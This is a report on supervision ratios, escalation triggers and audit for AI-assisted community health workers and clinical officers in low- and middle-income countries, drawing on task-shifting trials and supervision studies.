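# Supervision ratios and escalation design for AI-assisted frontline workers with little expert oversight

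## Who are these workers, and what does it mean to oversee them?

A *frontline worker* is a person who gives care directly to patients with far less training than a doctor. Examples include community health workers, who visit homes in their own village, and clinical officers, who run a consulting room with a diploma rather than a medical degree. Many health systems have relied on such workers for decades, usually with a nurse or doctor available to answer questions and check their work. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now let many of these workers also get medical advice from a phone or the clinic's record software. Overseeing AI-assisted workers means protecting patients when the advice or the worker is wrong, by arranging who checks, how often, and at what point in a patient's care.

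There are too few doctors to do the work themselves. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Health systems respond with *task-shifting*, which means moving tasks such as treating malaria or prescribing blood pressure drugs from highly trained staff to workers with shorter training. This widens access, but poor care is also a problem. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from conditions that health care can treat occur among people who reached the health system but did not get good enough care.

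### Four cadres

Health planners use the word "cadre" for a category of staff with its own training and job description, and cadres differ a great deal. Kenyan clinical officers complete a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and then work much as general practitioners do. They take histories, examine patients, order tests, prescribe, and decide who goes to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues tested AI advice with 103 of these officers in 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. The officers worked alone in their consulting rooms, and the median visit took 11 minutes.

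Nigeria's community health extension workers also hold a three-year diploma, but the course prepares them for a narrower job: outreach, basic preventive and curative care, maternal health, and referring harder cases. On paper they work under a nurse or a medical officer (a fully qualified physician). *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) notes that in understaffed rural clinics they may be the main provider. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, the same team's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, reports that only a small proportion of Nigeria's primary care patients see a medical officer. The team's study, in two private clinics in the city of Kano, enrolled the broad mix of patients that a short-staffed public clinic might see. The workers said that 77% of these patients would have gone on to a physician outside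 the study, which suggests how far the job can exceed the training.

Lesotho's community health workers are lay people whom their villages elect. The government pays them a stipend of $40 a month. Pay for such work in Africa ranges from $10 to $300 a month, with a median of $50, according to ReliefWeb. Each worker belongs to a nearby health facility, where the group meets monthly, restocks medicine and can ask the nurses for guidance. Gerber, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho*, gave every worker in their trial five days of training, and two more days to those who would treat patients. With this training and a tablet, workers started people on metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, and raised the dose week by week. *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled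 hypertension* (2026) reports a trial in the same villages in which lay workers started and adjusted blood pressure drugs.

India has around a million accredited social health activists, or ASHAs. Each is a woman from the village she serves, typically one for about 1,000 people. The state gives her a few weeks of training in instalments and pays her largely by the task: going with a woman to hospital for a birth, bringing a child for vaccination, visiting a newborn at home. She carries a small kit of medicines, but her most important clinical act is to notice a danger sign and get the patient to a facility. The ASHAs and the Lesotho workers fit the World Health Organization's definition of a community health worker well. *The case for community health workers in high income countries* (2026) reports that the definition covers people who live in the community they serve and have less formal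 education and training than nurses or doctors.

These workers seem to need different kinds of oversight, because a clinical officer mostly needs a second opinion on unusual cases, while an ASHA needs to know which signs mean that a child must reach a clinic that night.

### Where software enters a visit

Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old with fever and fast breathing, which could mean malaria, pneumonia or both. At several points in the visit, the worker could use *decision support*, which is software that advises on diagnosis, treatment or referral but leaves the decision to the worker.

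A fixed algorithm on a phone guides the worker from the start, with each answer determining the next question until the app gives a result such as treating at home or going to the health centre. Rwanda's national app for community health workers works this way. It had reached 1,500 workers by December 2024, according to Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*. The workers check on each patient again on day five. The same entries always lead to the same result, so a health ministry can inspect every branch before release. However, Menon and colleagues warn that a closed decision tree may handle unusual illness, or illness outside its scope, poorly. The worker still has to judge whether a child's breathing counts as fast and whether to follow the result.

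A chatbot responds only when the worker asks it something, so she has to notice that she has a question and put it into words. Its only information about the child is what she types or says. It can answer questions that a fixed algorithm doesn't cover, but nobody can inspect all its possible answers beforehand, as they can with a fixed algorithm.

A check of the written note comes after the worker has formed a view. In Penda's clinics the software automatically processed the record as the clinical officer filled it in, and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice. In Kano the extension worker submitted a draft plan and revised it after reading the feedback. In both cases the software works only from what the worker has written, so it may pass a tidy entry about a cough even if nobody listened to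 the child's chest.

The worker decides what to look for, what to write down and whether the advice fits the child in the room. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026) write in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* that "Frontline workers remain accountable." They favour hybrid tools that use a language model as the interface and structured rules from clinical guidelines to generate the advice, so that a reviewer can trace how the tool produced it.

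The worker also decides whether to involve somebody else. *Escalation* means passing a case or question to someone with more training or authority. An *escalation trigger* is the condition that starts it: a danger sign, a software alert, or the worker's own doubt. *Referral*, one possible result of escalation, means sending the patient to a higher level of care. If a nurse on the phone says to give the antibiotic and look at the child again tomorrow, the worker has escalated without referring. Gerber and colleagues wrote some of their triggers as numbers. The tablet prompted the worker to consult a health professional before any treatment began if the patient's blood glucose was above 16.7 mmol/l at a random time or above 14.0 mmol/l after fasting, or if thirst, heavy urination and weight loss appeared together. Such rules don't depend on the worker feeling unsure, which helps because people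 are often sure when they are wrong.

### How widely the tools have spread

In late 2026, AI programmes for these workers are still mostly small, though many workers already use AI themselves. A map that the researcher Nate Miller updated this year lists 44 AI programmes for community health workers in low- and middle-income countries, 23 of which use a language model. Eleven claim national scale, but several of those turned out to cover one district or to have only a funded plan to expand. Around 20 of the 44 run entirely outside government. Nkosi (2026), in *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI*, reported in November that officials and aid organisations at a meeting blamed poor data, incompatible systems and incomplete regulation for keeping such projects isolated. Rule-based software is much more widely used. The Community Health Toolkit, the open-source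 platform under Lesotho's tablet app, supports 200,000 health workers in 24 countries, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026). Last Mile Health, a charity that works with African governments, cites a survey of just over 200 community health workers in 12 countries, in which 80% already used AI tools in their daily work and half had received no training in them or only very brief training. The sample is small and may lean towards workers with phones. Some larger published figures do not measure these workers' current use of AI. The 4.4 million mothers in Williams (2026), in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, get messages directly rather than through a worker, and the 1,000 clinics in OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) are a target for 2028.

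### Three moments at which an expert can act

An expert can approve the plan before treatment, give advice during the visit, or review the case afterwards. These options differ widely in cost and in which errors the expert can catch.

For research reasons, the Kano study used the fullest form of approval. After the extension worker wrote a plan, a medical officer examined the same patient from the beginning, made a separate plan and treated the patient according to that second plan. An expert who examines the patient can catch nearly any error, including a missed sign, a wrong diagnosis or a bad AI suggestion that the worker accepted. But every patient then needs two consultations. Brey and colleagues mention rural nurses who may treat more than 70 patients a day. If a doctor spent 11 minutes on each patient, as a Penda clinical officer does, re-examining 70 patients would take almost 13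 hours, so one doctor could not keep up with one such nurse. A doctor who only read and signed the notes, at two minutes each, would need a little over two hours, but would miss anything the worker had not written down, and patients would still have to wait for the signature. Where doctors are scarce, approval seems practical only for a short list of dangerous decisions.

Advice during the visit takes expert time only when somebody asks for it. In Ethiopia, Last Mile Health and the health ministry built HEP Assist, a call centre in which a clinical supervisor talks the worker through a hard case with the help of an AI tool that draws only on ministry protocols. By March 2026, more than 650 workers from 62 health centres had used it for over 6,700 consultations. Workers called eight times in two months on average, and nearly half of the calls involved complex clinical reasoning. Last Mile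 Health reports that the service resolved 90% of calls, meaning that the worker got the guidance she asked for, but this figure does not measure how the patients fared. The larger limit is that a worker who is confident but mistaken will not call unless a danger-sign rule or a software alert makes her do it.

*Audit* is the review of a sample of finished cases to find errors that nobody escalated. The workload depends on the sample size. One in twenty notes from the nurse with 70 patients a day is three or four notes a day. Audit can catch mistakes that workers made confidently, with a workload that a thinly staffed health system can manage. It can also reveal patterns that no single visit would show, such as one worker giving antibiotics for every fever. Penda runs regular audits, with peer review and feedback to each clinician. Small samples often miss rare errors. A mistake that occurs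 once in 1,000 cases has only about a one in ten chance of appearing among 100 notes.

Audit also comes after the patient has gone home, although a quick one can still help. In Kano, physicians reviewed each record that evening or the next day and flagged patients whose test results called for follow-up. A harder problem is that an auditor usually has only the worker's own account. Abaluck and colleagues argue that a later review of notes cannot allow for what the worker missed or chose not to record, and their results support this. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, while the physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. If AI makes notes read better without making care better, audits of notes will overstate its benefit. Rwanda's day-five visit may be a partial remedy, since an auditor can then compare the note with what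 happened to the patient.

Besides handling single cases, programmes oversee the worker, chiefly through *supportive supervision*, in which a supervisor regularly observes the worker, gives feedback and helps solve problems rather than only inspecting. The *supervision ratio*, written 1:N, is the number of workers for whom one supervisor is responsible. It limits how much attention each worker can get, but it does not determine how the supervisor spends the time. At the same ratio, one supervisor might sit in on visits while another spends the month collecting forms. In Lesotho, study staff followed each worker's activity on a web dashboard between monthly meetings at the clinic. Many supervisors elsewhere lack this information. Last Mile Health describes them as stretched thin across large areas and unable to tell, at any given time, which workers need help.

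AI advice can weaken these arrangements through automation bias and skill decay. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output with too little checking, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. *Skill decay* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, including when a machine has taken over the task. Advice that workers seek from colleagues during a visit is the most vulnerable, because workers often ask for it only when they have doubts. A clinical officer who trusts the tool's green light has no reason to call anyone, and one who has not reasoned through a fever alone for a year may stop noticing when something is wrong. In the survey that Last Mile Health cites, one worker in six did not feel confident about when to question or override an AI recommendation. Agweyu and colleagues raise the possibility that sustained reliance on a tool like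 theirs could erode clinicians' skills, but their trial enrolled patients for less than three months, which is probably too short to show such a loss.

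## When has it been safe to give a doctor's task to a less-trained worker?

In the strongest randomised trials of task-shifting, patients did about as well as under usual care, or better. But the workers had a narrow task and a written protocol, and could refer difficult patients to a professional. Whether the results apply to a worker with a chatbot depends on how much of the safety came from those conditions.

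### Blood pressure treatment in Lesotho's villages

The main evidence on lay people who prescribe comes from a trial in Lesotho, *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension*. People in Lesotho normally go to a health facility to start or adjust drugs for hypertension (persistently high blood pressure). In more than half of the trial's villages, that meant crossing a river or a mountain or travelling over 10 km. The researchers randomly divided 103 villages into two groups. In both, the village's lay worker screened adults at home. In control villages, the worker gave lifestyle advice and referred people with high blood pressure to the facility. In intervention villages, the worker could also treat them, guided at each step by a tablet app.

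The trial enrolled 547 adults with blood pressure of 140/90 mmHg or higher. A year later, 58% of those in intervention villages had a reading below 140/90, against 48% in control villages, counting everyone without a final reading as uncontrolled. Among people with a final reading, the figures were 69% and 55%. The main result is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.01 to 2.29, where 1 means no difference. The lay workers took the readings that decided the outcome and knew which group their village was in, but they probably had little room to bias the result because they used an automatic cuff and an app that averaged the last two of three readings.

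Much of the gain seems to have come from people getting treatment at all. Among those who were not taking blood pressure drugs at the start, 88% in the intervention villages began treatment, against 37% in the control villages. Patients on treatment did not seem to take their pills more reliably under the lay workers. In the intervention villages, 78% reported missing no dose in the past four days, compared with 88% in the control villages, though the difference may be due to chance. The trial therefore compared a nearby lay worker with professionals whom many patients never reached. It is good evidence that people in remote villages are better off when a lay worker can treat them, but much weaker evidence that a lay worker treats a given patient as well as a nurse would.

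### What the workers were allowed to decide

The app kept the decisions simple, with four possible prescriptions in all. A diagnosis required two raised blood pressure readings on different days, or two readings of at least 180/110 on the same day, at least half an hour apart. The treatment was one pill that combines two standard blood pressure drugs, amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide, in a low or a high dose. The app recommended referral if the high dose failed or if the patient had side effects, alarm signs or possible reasons not to take the drugs. Eligible patients could also get fixed doses of aspirin and a statin, which lowers cholesterol.

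Under the trial's protocol, *Community-based management of arterial hypertension and cardiovascular risk factors* (Gerber, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a worker who was unsure could ask both the study's supervising staff and the facility's nurses. After 12 months, 190 of the 220 intervention patients in care were with their lay worker and 30 were at the facility. Of those 30, 12 had not reached the target on the high dose, 3 could not tolerate the pill, and 15 preferred the facility. About one patient in 15 had therefore moved for a clinical reason, a load that a small facility could plausibly handle.

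Under this simple approach, people with diabetes or chronic kidney disease missed out on a different class of drug that would have benefited them, and some younger patients may have needed a lower target. The researchers accepted these drawbacks partly because the combined pill is affordable and reasonably safe where nobody can monitor the salts in a patient's blood.

Diabetes needed tighter limits. In the sister trial, workers could raise metformin to at most 2 g a day. They cut the dose if blood glucose fell below 4.4 mmol/l, and referred patients whose glucose stayed too high on that maximum dose. The app prompted workers to consult a professional about people already on insulin or more than one diabetes drug. As a result, lay workers were managing only 52 of the 99 intervention patients in care after a year.

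Gerber and colleagues planned to include 240 people in the main analysis but found only 103, partly because diabetes was rarer than expected. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the previous months, was 6.5% with the lay workers and 7.1% with referral. The adjusted difference was 0.46 percentage points in the lay workers' favour, but the confidence interval runs from 1.14 points in their favour to 0.22 against. As with hypertension, the gain in access was clearer. In the intervention villages, 81% of untreated patients started treatment, compared with 41% in the other villages.

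### How much safety these trials could show

In the hypertension trial, three people died in the intervention villages and six in the control villages, and the researchers linked none of the deaths to the study. Nine intervention patients had swollen ankles, a side effect of amlodipine, and the swelling went away after they changed drugs. In the diabetes trial, seven of 120 intervention patients and six of 132 control patients died, and nobody reported a side effect of the medicines.

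These numbers are reassuring about common harms, but trials of this size miss rare ones. When none of 273 patients has a serious reaction to a drug, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 90 (a rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of patients). At that rate, a national programme that treated 50,000 people would seriously harm more than 500. The lay workers also gathered most of the reports of harm, by asking patients and relatives and reading patients' health booklets, so a harm that nobody recognised could have gone unrecorded. The better reason to expect few serious reactions is that both drugs have a good safety record at these doses.

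Other programmes have handed over less of the decision, or handed it to better-trained people. Siedner, Magula and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in rural South Africa in which community health workers collected readings and delivered medicines while nurses decided on treatment remotely with the help of an app. Blood pressure control improved significantly, according to the research institute AHRI. In China, a trial with 33,995 participants found that "village doctors" who prescribed on their own to people with high blood pressure also reduced deaths. But village doctors there have three years of medical education or 20 years of practice. *Feasibility study of a novel mHealth clinical decision support application*, a six-month study of 32 patients in Guatemala, found that community health workers and their supervising physicians agreed with the app's drug recommendations 96.7% of the time.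 That suggests the app's advice was sensible, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have caught a bad recommendation.

### Harder tasks: HIV drugs and depression

HIV treatment was a harder task, and nurses took it on. In South Africa's Free State province, only doctors could prescribe antiretroviral drugs, which suppress HIV, and many patients died waiting to see one. *Implementing nurse-initiated and managed antiretroviral treatment (NIMART) in South Africa* reports that the province decided to test nurse prescribing in a trial because of doubts about its safety. The trial, called STRETCH, randomly assigned 31 clinics (Fairall, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012, *Task shifting of antiretroviral treatment from doctors to primary-care nurses*). In 16 of them, nurses could renew prescriptions for patients already on treatment and, later, start new patients on it.

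Among 6,231 patients already on treatment, 71% in the nurse-prescribing clinics and 70% in the others had undetectable virus a year later. The difference was well within the six-point margin set in advance for equivalence. Among 9,252 patients not yet on treatment, about a fifth died in each group over a median of 16 months. The nurse-prescribing clinics also diagnosed more tuberculosis (20% of patients compared with 13%), and no outcome was worse there. Chen and Alam (2019), in *STRETCHing HIV treatment*, reanalysed the data on virus levels and deaths with other statistical models and reached the same main conclusions.

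STRETCH is stronger evidence for letting nurses renew prescriptions than for letting them start treatment. The nurses took over renewals with little trouble, but they started only 26% of the patients who began treatment in their clinics. The similar death rates therefore come from a system in which doctors still started treatment for about three in four patients.

The protocol also required a doctor to start treatment for the riskiest patients (Uebel, Fairall and colleagues, 2011, *Task shifting and integration of HIV care into primary care*). These were people who were pregnant, bedbound, on tuberculosis or other long-term medicine, or previously treated for HIV, and people with AIDS-stage illness or a CD4 count, a measure of immune strength, below 50. After treatment began, a falling CD4 count, detectable virus or a new clinical problem sent the patient back to a doctor.

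Fairall and colleagues give several reasons why nurses started so few patients on treatment. The province had sent more doctors to the control clinics, and it had no money for new treatment for three months. Many nurses also hesitated to start treatment when they could refer the patient to a doctor. Their caution may have protected some patients, but it could also do harm because people in the province were dying on the waiting list.

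Talking therapy for depression is a different kind of task, because it has no drug dose to limit. In *Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention*, Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016) tested the Friendship Bench, a talking therapy that lay health workers deliver on a bench outside a clinic. Zimbabwe had ten psychiatrists for 13 million people at the time. The workers, all women, had an average of ten years of schooling. Over six sessions they followed a detailed script in which the patient names a problem, such as unemployment, picks a workable solution and plans how to carry it out. The trial covered 24 clinics in Harare and 573 patients who scored at least 9 on a 14-point questionnaire about symptoms of depression and anxiety.

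Six months later, the average score was 3.8 in the therapy group and 8.9 in the control group, which received usual care plus extra information and support. Depression symptoms were above a set cut-off in 14% of the therapy group and 50% of the control group. The researchers found no evidence of harm. At follow-up, six people in the therapy group had suicidal thoughts, compared with 32 in the control group.

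The researchers excluded pregnant women and people with suicidal intent, psychosis, dementia or end-stage AIDS. People with suicidal thoughts but no intent could take part, and *Trained lay health workers reduce common mental disorder symptoms* (Munetsi, Simms and colleagues, 2018) reports that the therapy helped them too. After the third session the worker repeated the questionnaire. A psychiatrist then assessed anyone whose score had risen by even one point or who had suicidal thoughts.

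The benefit may not extend to every group of patients. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* describes a later Zimbabwean trial among people with HIV in which 88% attended all six sessions, but neither depression nor distress had improved relative to the comparison group after 12 months. If a scripted therapy can work in one group of patients and fail in another, a good result for one task is weak evidence for delegating a different one.

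### The people behind the workers

| | Lesotho, both trials | STRETCH | Friendship Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Lay people from the village | Professional nurses | Lay health workers already attached to clinics |
| Training for the new task | One or two weeks on screening and data (the reports differ), two days on treatment | Two-week HIV course, six to eight sessions on guidelines, four sessions on prescribing | Nine days |
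| Regular contact | Monthly meeting at the facility; remote monitoring by study staff | Monthly visit from a clinic supervisor; visit from the trial's coordinating doctor about every four months in the first year | Supervision by senior health promotion officers; recording of every session, with a checklist |
| Who took harder cases | Facility staff | 24 doctors, off site for 11 of the 16 clinics | Supervisor trained in mental health; psychiatrist |

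The amount of checking varied widely between the trials. The STRETCH nurses saw the coordinating doctor only a few times a year, although they could also phone her, and many had no doctor on site. The Friendship Bench workers had every session recorded, which comes to more than 700 hours of audio for 286 patients with about five sessions each of at least half an hour. The difference may make sense, since a nurse's prescription leaves a record and a blood test shows whether it worked, while a form can't show what a counsellor said. But none of these trials varied the supervision while holding everything else constant, so they cannot show how much was necessary.

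The Lesotho study also paid each worker $20 a month on top of the government stipend, in both groups of villages, and its staff monitored the data for safety. Fairall and colleagues warn that nurse prescribing could be less effective than in their trial if a health system introduces it without enough clinical and management support. A programme that copies the task without the support cannot rely on the trial's results.

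### From a narrow protocol to a tool that advises on anything

These trials tested a package of a worker, a protocol, a supply of drugs and a route to a professional, usually against a system that patients struggled to reach. None of them compared workers who had a decision-support tool with the same workers without one, so we can't tell how much the tool contributed. In Lesotho, even the control workers carried the tablet, which they used for screening and data collection.

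Some findings should still carry over to AI tools. People with a week or two of training can take a careful measurement, follow branching instructions and refer patients the instructions exclude. They should be able to do this when a language model explains the steps in their own language or helps with the form, provided the approved protocol still determines the drug. If an AI tool lets a lay worker start effective treatment for people who would otherwise get none, much of the benefit seen in Lesotho would probably follow, whatever kind of software the tablet runs.

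The safety record carries over much less well, because it applies to a short list of permitted decisions, and a chatbot's suggestions have no such limit. If the Lesotho app prescribed to the wrong patient, that patient would in most cases get a modest dose of a common drug they should not be taking.

The medicines workers can provide also limit what they can do. An ASHA with a small kit of medicines cannot act on a suggestion to start insulin, while a Kenyan clinical officer can prescribe much of what a chatbot might propose. The trials are therefore a better guide to the risk of wrong drugs from AI-assisted lay workers than from AI-assisted clinical officers. Limits on medicines don't prevent wrong reassurance, though, and a chatbot can do serious harm by convincing an ASHA that a sick child can wait until morning.

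The kind of illness may matter even more than the software. High blood pressure, diabetes, HIV and depression all develop slowly, and the worker or a laboratory can repeat a measurement for each, usually detecting failed treatment with weeks or months left to act. A worker who sees a two-year-old with fever and fast breathing has one visit and perhaps a few hours. The trials also sorted patients by rule before treatment began, whereas a worker in a general clinic sees whoever walks in.

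It seems unfair to judge AI advice for clinical officers and extension workers by the trials above. These workers already treat nearly everyone who comes, often with little supervision, and none of those trials tested whether that is safe. A second opinion from a language model doesn't give them any new task, so the relevant evidence seems to be a direct comparison of care with and without the AI.

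The objection is weaker when the tool expands what the worker does. For example, a lay worker who used to refer every rash might begin treating rashes because the chatbot offers a diagnosis. The worker has then taken on a new task without anyone deciding which patients are eligible, which drugs are allowed or who takes the difficult cases. In Lesotho, the researchers settled such questions with the health ministry and tried the scheme in ten other villages before the trial. In the Free State, planning took 18 months of meetings, and a provincial committee gave nurses formal permission to prescribe.

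The Free State's way of introducing the change may also be easier to reuse than its results. The nurses began by renewing prescriptions for patients whose treatment was already working, and each clinic moved on to new patients when its staff judged it ready. Two of the 16 clinics never reached that stage because of problems with staffing and drug distribution, so their nurses kept renewing prescriptions while doctors started new patients on treatment. A programme could introduce AI advice in the same order. Workers would first use it for stable patients whose next reading will reveal a mistake, and would take on new diagnoses only after supervisors had seen how they handled the easier decisions.

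## Does supervision improve the work, and which parts of it matter?

Starting workers on easier decisions protects patients only if a supervisor can tell when they are ready for harder ones. The task-shifting trials did not vary supervision on its own, but other researchers have, mostly in programmes without AI. In their studies, supervision usually improved care modestly. It seems to increase how much of the job workers do more reliably than it improves how well they do it.

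### What 81 studies add up to

Rowe, Ross-Degnan and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices*, analysed 81 studies from 36 low- and middle-income countries. They looked at what workers did, such as the percentage of patients who got the right treatment, and not at whether the patients recovered. They calculated each effect as

effect = (follow-up − baseline) in the supervised group − (follow-up − baseline) in the comparison group.

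If correct treatment rises from 40% to 60% among supervised workers and from 40% to 49% among the others, the effect is 20 − 9 = 11 percentage points. The subtraction removes any improvement that would have happened anyway, such as from a new ministry guideline. Most studies measured several practices, so the researchers took the median effect within each comparison and then the median across comparisons.

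For professional staff, mainly nurses and doctors in health facilities, routine supervision alone beat no intervention by a median of 10.7 points. The nine comparisons behind that figure ranged from 2.1 to 67.8 points, and with so few results, a few new studies could move the median a long way. Adding supervision to something else, such as training, produced a median extra gain of only 4.1 points. All four comparisons behind that figure had a high or very high risk of bias.

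The gain may be smaller because training had already removed some of the errors that a supervisor would have corrected. But the two figures come from different studies, so other differences between the studies could also be responsible. When a programme gives workers AI advice, any supervision will nearly always come on top of training and software, so a gain of about 4 points is probably more realistic.

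Even these figures rest on weak evidence. Fewer than half of the 81 studies had a low or moderate risk of bias, and the typical study followed workers for only six months. For lay workers, Rowe and colleagues found four eligible studies, with results too varied to summarise in one number. The 10.7-point figure therefore cannot be applied to an ASHA or a village health worker in Lesotho.

Other reviews are no more conclusive. Bosch-Capblanch, Liaqat and Garner (2011), in *Managerial supervision to improve primary health care in low- and middle-income countries*, were uncertain whether supervision had any substantial benefit. *Supportive supervision of nurses and its impact on healthcare access* (2025) found only five eligible studies from sub-Saharan Africa, three of them purely qualitative. Two studies reviewed in *Capacity-building interventions for health extension workers in Ethiopia*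 (2025) found that supervision improved workers' skills, but another found no significant effect on whether workers treated common childhood illnesses correctly.

### Supervision as health systems usually deliver it

Trials tend to test supervision backed by extra money and staff. *Enhancing health professional clinical performance through supervision strategies* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary supervision, using national surveys from eight countries. Observers watched 6,722 nurses and doctors care for 20,880 sick children and gave one point for each of 20 recommended steps completed. After adjustment for differences between workers, patients and facilities, workers who reported any supervision in the past six months scored only 0.1 points higher than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

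Supervision with feedback was associated with a gain of 0.17 points, and supervision combined with training in child health with a gain of 0.51. Both differences were statistically significant, but even the larger one is small, at about half a step out of 20, and it may reflect the training rather than the supervision. Supervision was also associated with better care in facilities that routinely carried out quality assurance (0.29 points), but not in other facilities.

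These are associations from a survey, and they may understate the benefit if managers send supervisors to the weakest clinics. Still, the gap between 10.7 points in trials and almost nothing in ordinary practice is large. One reason may be that many routine visits have little to do with patients. *Health services supervision in a protracted crisis* reports that supportive visits in South Sudan dealt mostly with administration and less with clinical care. A survey would still count these visits as supervision.

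### Which features went with larger gains

Rowe and colleagues also compared studies in which supervisors worked in different ways, to see which features of supervision were associated with a larger effect. This comparison covered only professional staff. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature made no difference.

| Feature of the supervision | Difference in effect, in percentage points (range across models) | p-value |
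|---|---|---|
| Supervisors solved problems together with the workers | 14.2 to 20.8 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Supervisors themselves received supervision | 8.8 to 11.5 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Supervisors gave explicit feedback | 4.1 to 9.4 | 0.14 to 0.32 |
| Supervisors used a standard checklist | 4.1 to 5.8 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| Supervisors received training | about 0 to 14.3 | 0.17 to 0.99 |
| Each additional visit during the study | −1.5 to −0.4 | 0.12 to 0.50 |

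Only joint problem-solving and supervising the supervisors passed the researchers' threshold of p < 0.10, which is looser than the usual 0.05. With seven features tested (the table leaves out visits per year), there would be about an even chance that at least one passed by luck alone. The models also explained no more than about a quarter of the variation between studies. Rowe and colleagues describe the results as a screening of hypotheses, which seems right.

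Both features could plausibly help, though. Supervisors have other duties, often lack management skills and change jobs, so someone above them may need to check that visits happen and help when they don't. Joint problem-solving deals with the reasons for a mistake as well as the mistake. If a nurse skips weighing children because the scale is in another room, she and the supervisor can move the scale. The supervisor's manner probably matters too. An earlier review by Bailey and colleagues, which Rowe and colleagues cite, found that problem-solving did not consistently improve care unless workers saw the supervisor as friendly and supportive.

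Checklists and supervisor training may help, but neither seems to guarantee better care. The estimated effects of checklists are positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and those of training range from a large benefit to none, depending on which studies the model included. A checklist could make visits worse if the supervisor spends the time filling it in, or better if it makes her watch a consultation from start to finish.

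### Does visiting more often help?

The most likely explanation for the negative figures for additional visits is that supervisors go more often to places that are doing badly, since it's hard to see how a visit would make care worse. In *Individual and contextual factors associated with community health workers’ performance*, a study from Kenya, workers who had more supervision also performed worse, and the researchers suspected this reason. In the same study, additional visits were associated with better performance when the supervisor knew more about health.

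Other problems make the results hard to interpret. Many studies did not report how often supervisors visited. Some may have surveyed workers whom supervisors had not visited, which would dilute any effect. Rowe and colleagues left out programmes with more than 12 visits a year, a frequency they considered unfeasible for most health systems, so their models cannot show whether weekly contact helps.

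A fairer test would assign workers at random to different schedules. The only such comparison with a low risk of bias in the analysis came from Ghana, where monthly supervision beat supervision every two months by 7.5 points. The workers were primary school teachers whom the researchers had trained to treat malaria (Afenyadu, Agyepong and colleagues, 2005, *Improving access to early treatment of malaria*). Treating one disease is very different from the work of a clinical officer with a full waiting room.

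The Ghana study also suggests that removing a chance to make a mistake can improve treatment more than extra visits to correct it. The teachers treated 75% of correctly diagnosed cases according to the protocol, and this rose to 97% when the researchers scaled up the scheme and packed the drug in advance. This was not a randomised comparison of packaging with supervision, so the gains from each cannot be compared exactly.

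Other evidence on frequency is mixed. *Systematic review of performance-enhancing health worker supervision approaches* (Deussom, Mwarey and colleagues, 2022) found that 23 of 31 approaches with monthly visits improved productivity and performance, against one of four with quarterly visits. The review included only studies with positive results, so programmes where monthly visits failed would not appear. *Improving Community Health Worker performance by using a personalised feedback dashboard* (Whidden, Kayentao and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in Madagascar where less frequent supervision was associated with worse performance and one in Kenya where frequency made no difference.

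Supervision is expensive relative to what these workers earn. In the few studies with usable data, a visit cost a median of $46 per professional worker, ranging from $10 to $343. Monthly visits at the median price come to $552 a year, more than the $480 Lesotho's government pays a village health worker. The only figure for lay workers, from Paraguay in 1992, was $77 a visit.

Whether the extra visits are worth the cost depends on how many patients the worker sees. Suppose that going from six visits a year to twelve raises the share of children treated correctly by 7.5 percentage points, and that each visit costs $46. A worker who treats 100 feverish children a year would then treat seven or eight more of them correctly for an extra $276, or about $37 each. For a worker who treats ten, the same $276 would add less than one correctly treated child a year, at about $370 per child. Giving every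 worker the same number of visits is therefore probably wasteful, even if monthly supervision is better on average.

### A performance dashboard in Mali

Whidden and colleagues tested whether better information makes supervision more effective. Their trial involved 148 community health workers who went door to door looking for sick people in Yirimadio, on the edge of Mali's capital, Bamako. Eight dedicated supervisors each oversaw 15 to 20 workers. Every worker had a weekly group meeting and a monthly individual session of about three hours. In the individual session, the supervisor visited households without the worker to ask about her work, then watched her work for at least an hour and discussed the results with her in private.

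The researchers randomly assigned 73 workers to have their monthly discussion with a personal dashboard and 75 to have it without one. The dashboard was a printed page with three measures from the previous month: the number of homes visited, the percentage of sick children under five treated within 24 hours of their first symptoms, and the percentage treated without any of 23 protocol errors. It showed each result beside that of the best-performing worker.

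Over six months, the dashboard added about 40 home visits per worker per month (95% confidence interval 4 to 76), on top of roughly 500 in the comparison group. Prompt treatment rose by 4.2 points more than in the comparison group and error-free treatment by 4.6 points more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The clear gain was in the number of visits. The interval for error-free treatment runs from 1.6 points worse to 10.7 points better, so quality may have improved by a worthwhile amount or not at all.

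The dashboard's effect may be larger than these figures suggest, because the same supervisors worked with both groups and could use what they learned from the dashboards in the weekly meetings that everyone attended. But workers recorded the data themselves. Supervisors phoned two households and one patient per worker each month to check the records and found nobody falsifying them, but a parent on the phone can't confirm that a worker counted a child's breaths properly.

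Both groups improved much more over the nine months than the dashboard alone could explain. Average monthly visits rose from 294 to 522, and error-free treatment of children rose from 50% to 67%. The trial can't isolate the effect of supervision because every worker received it. About half of the workers had also only started the job in 2015, so they would probably have improved with practice. The gains levelled off during the trial, and a third of sick children were still getting care with at least one error.

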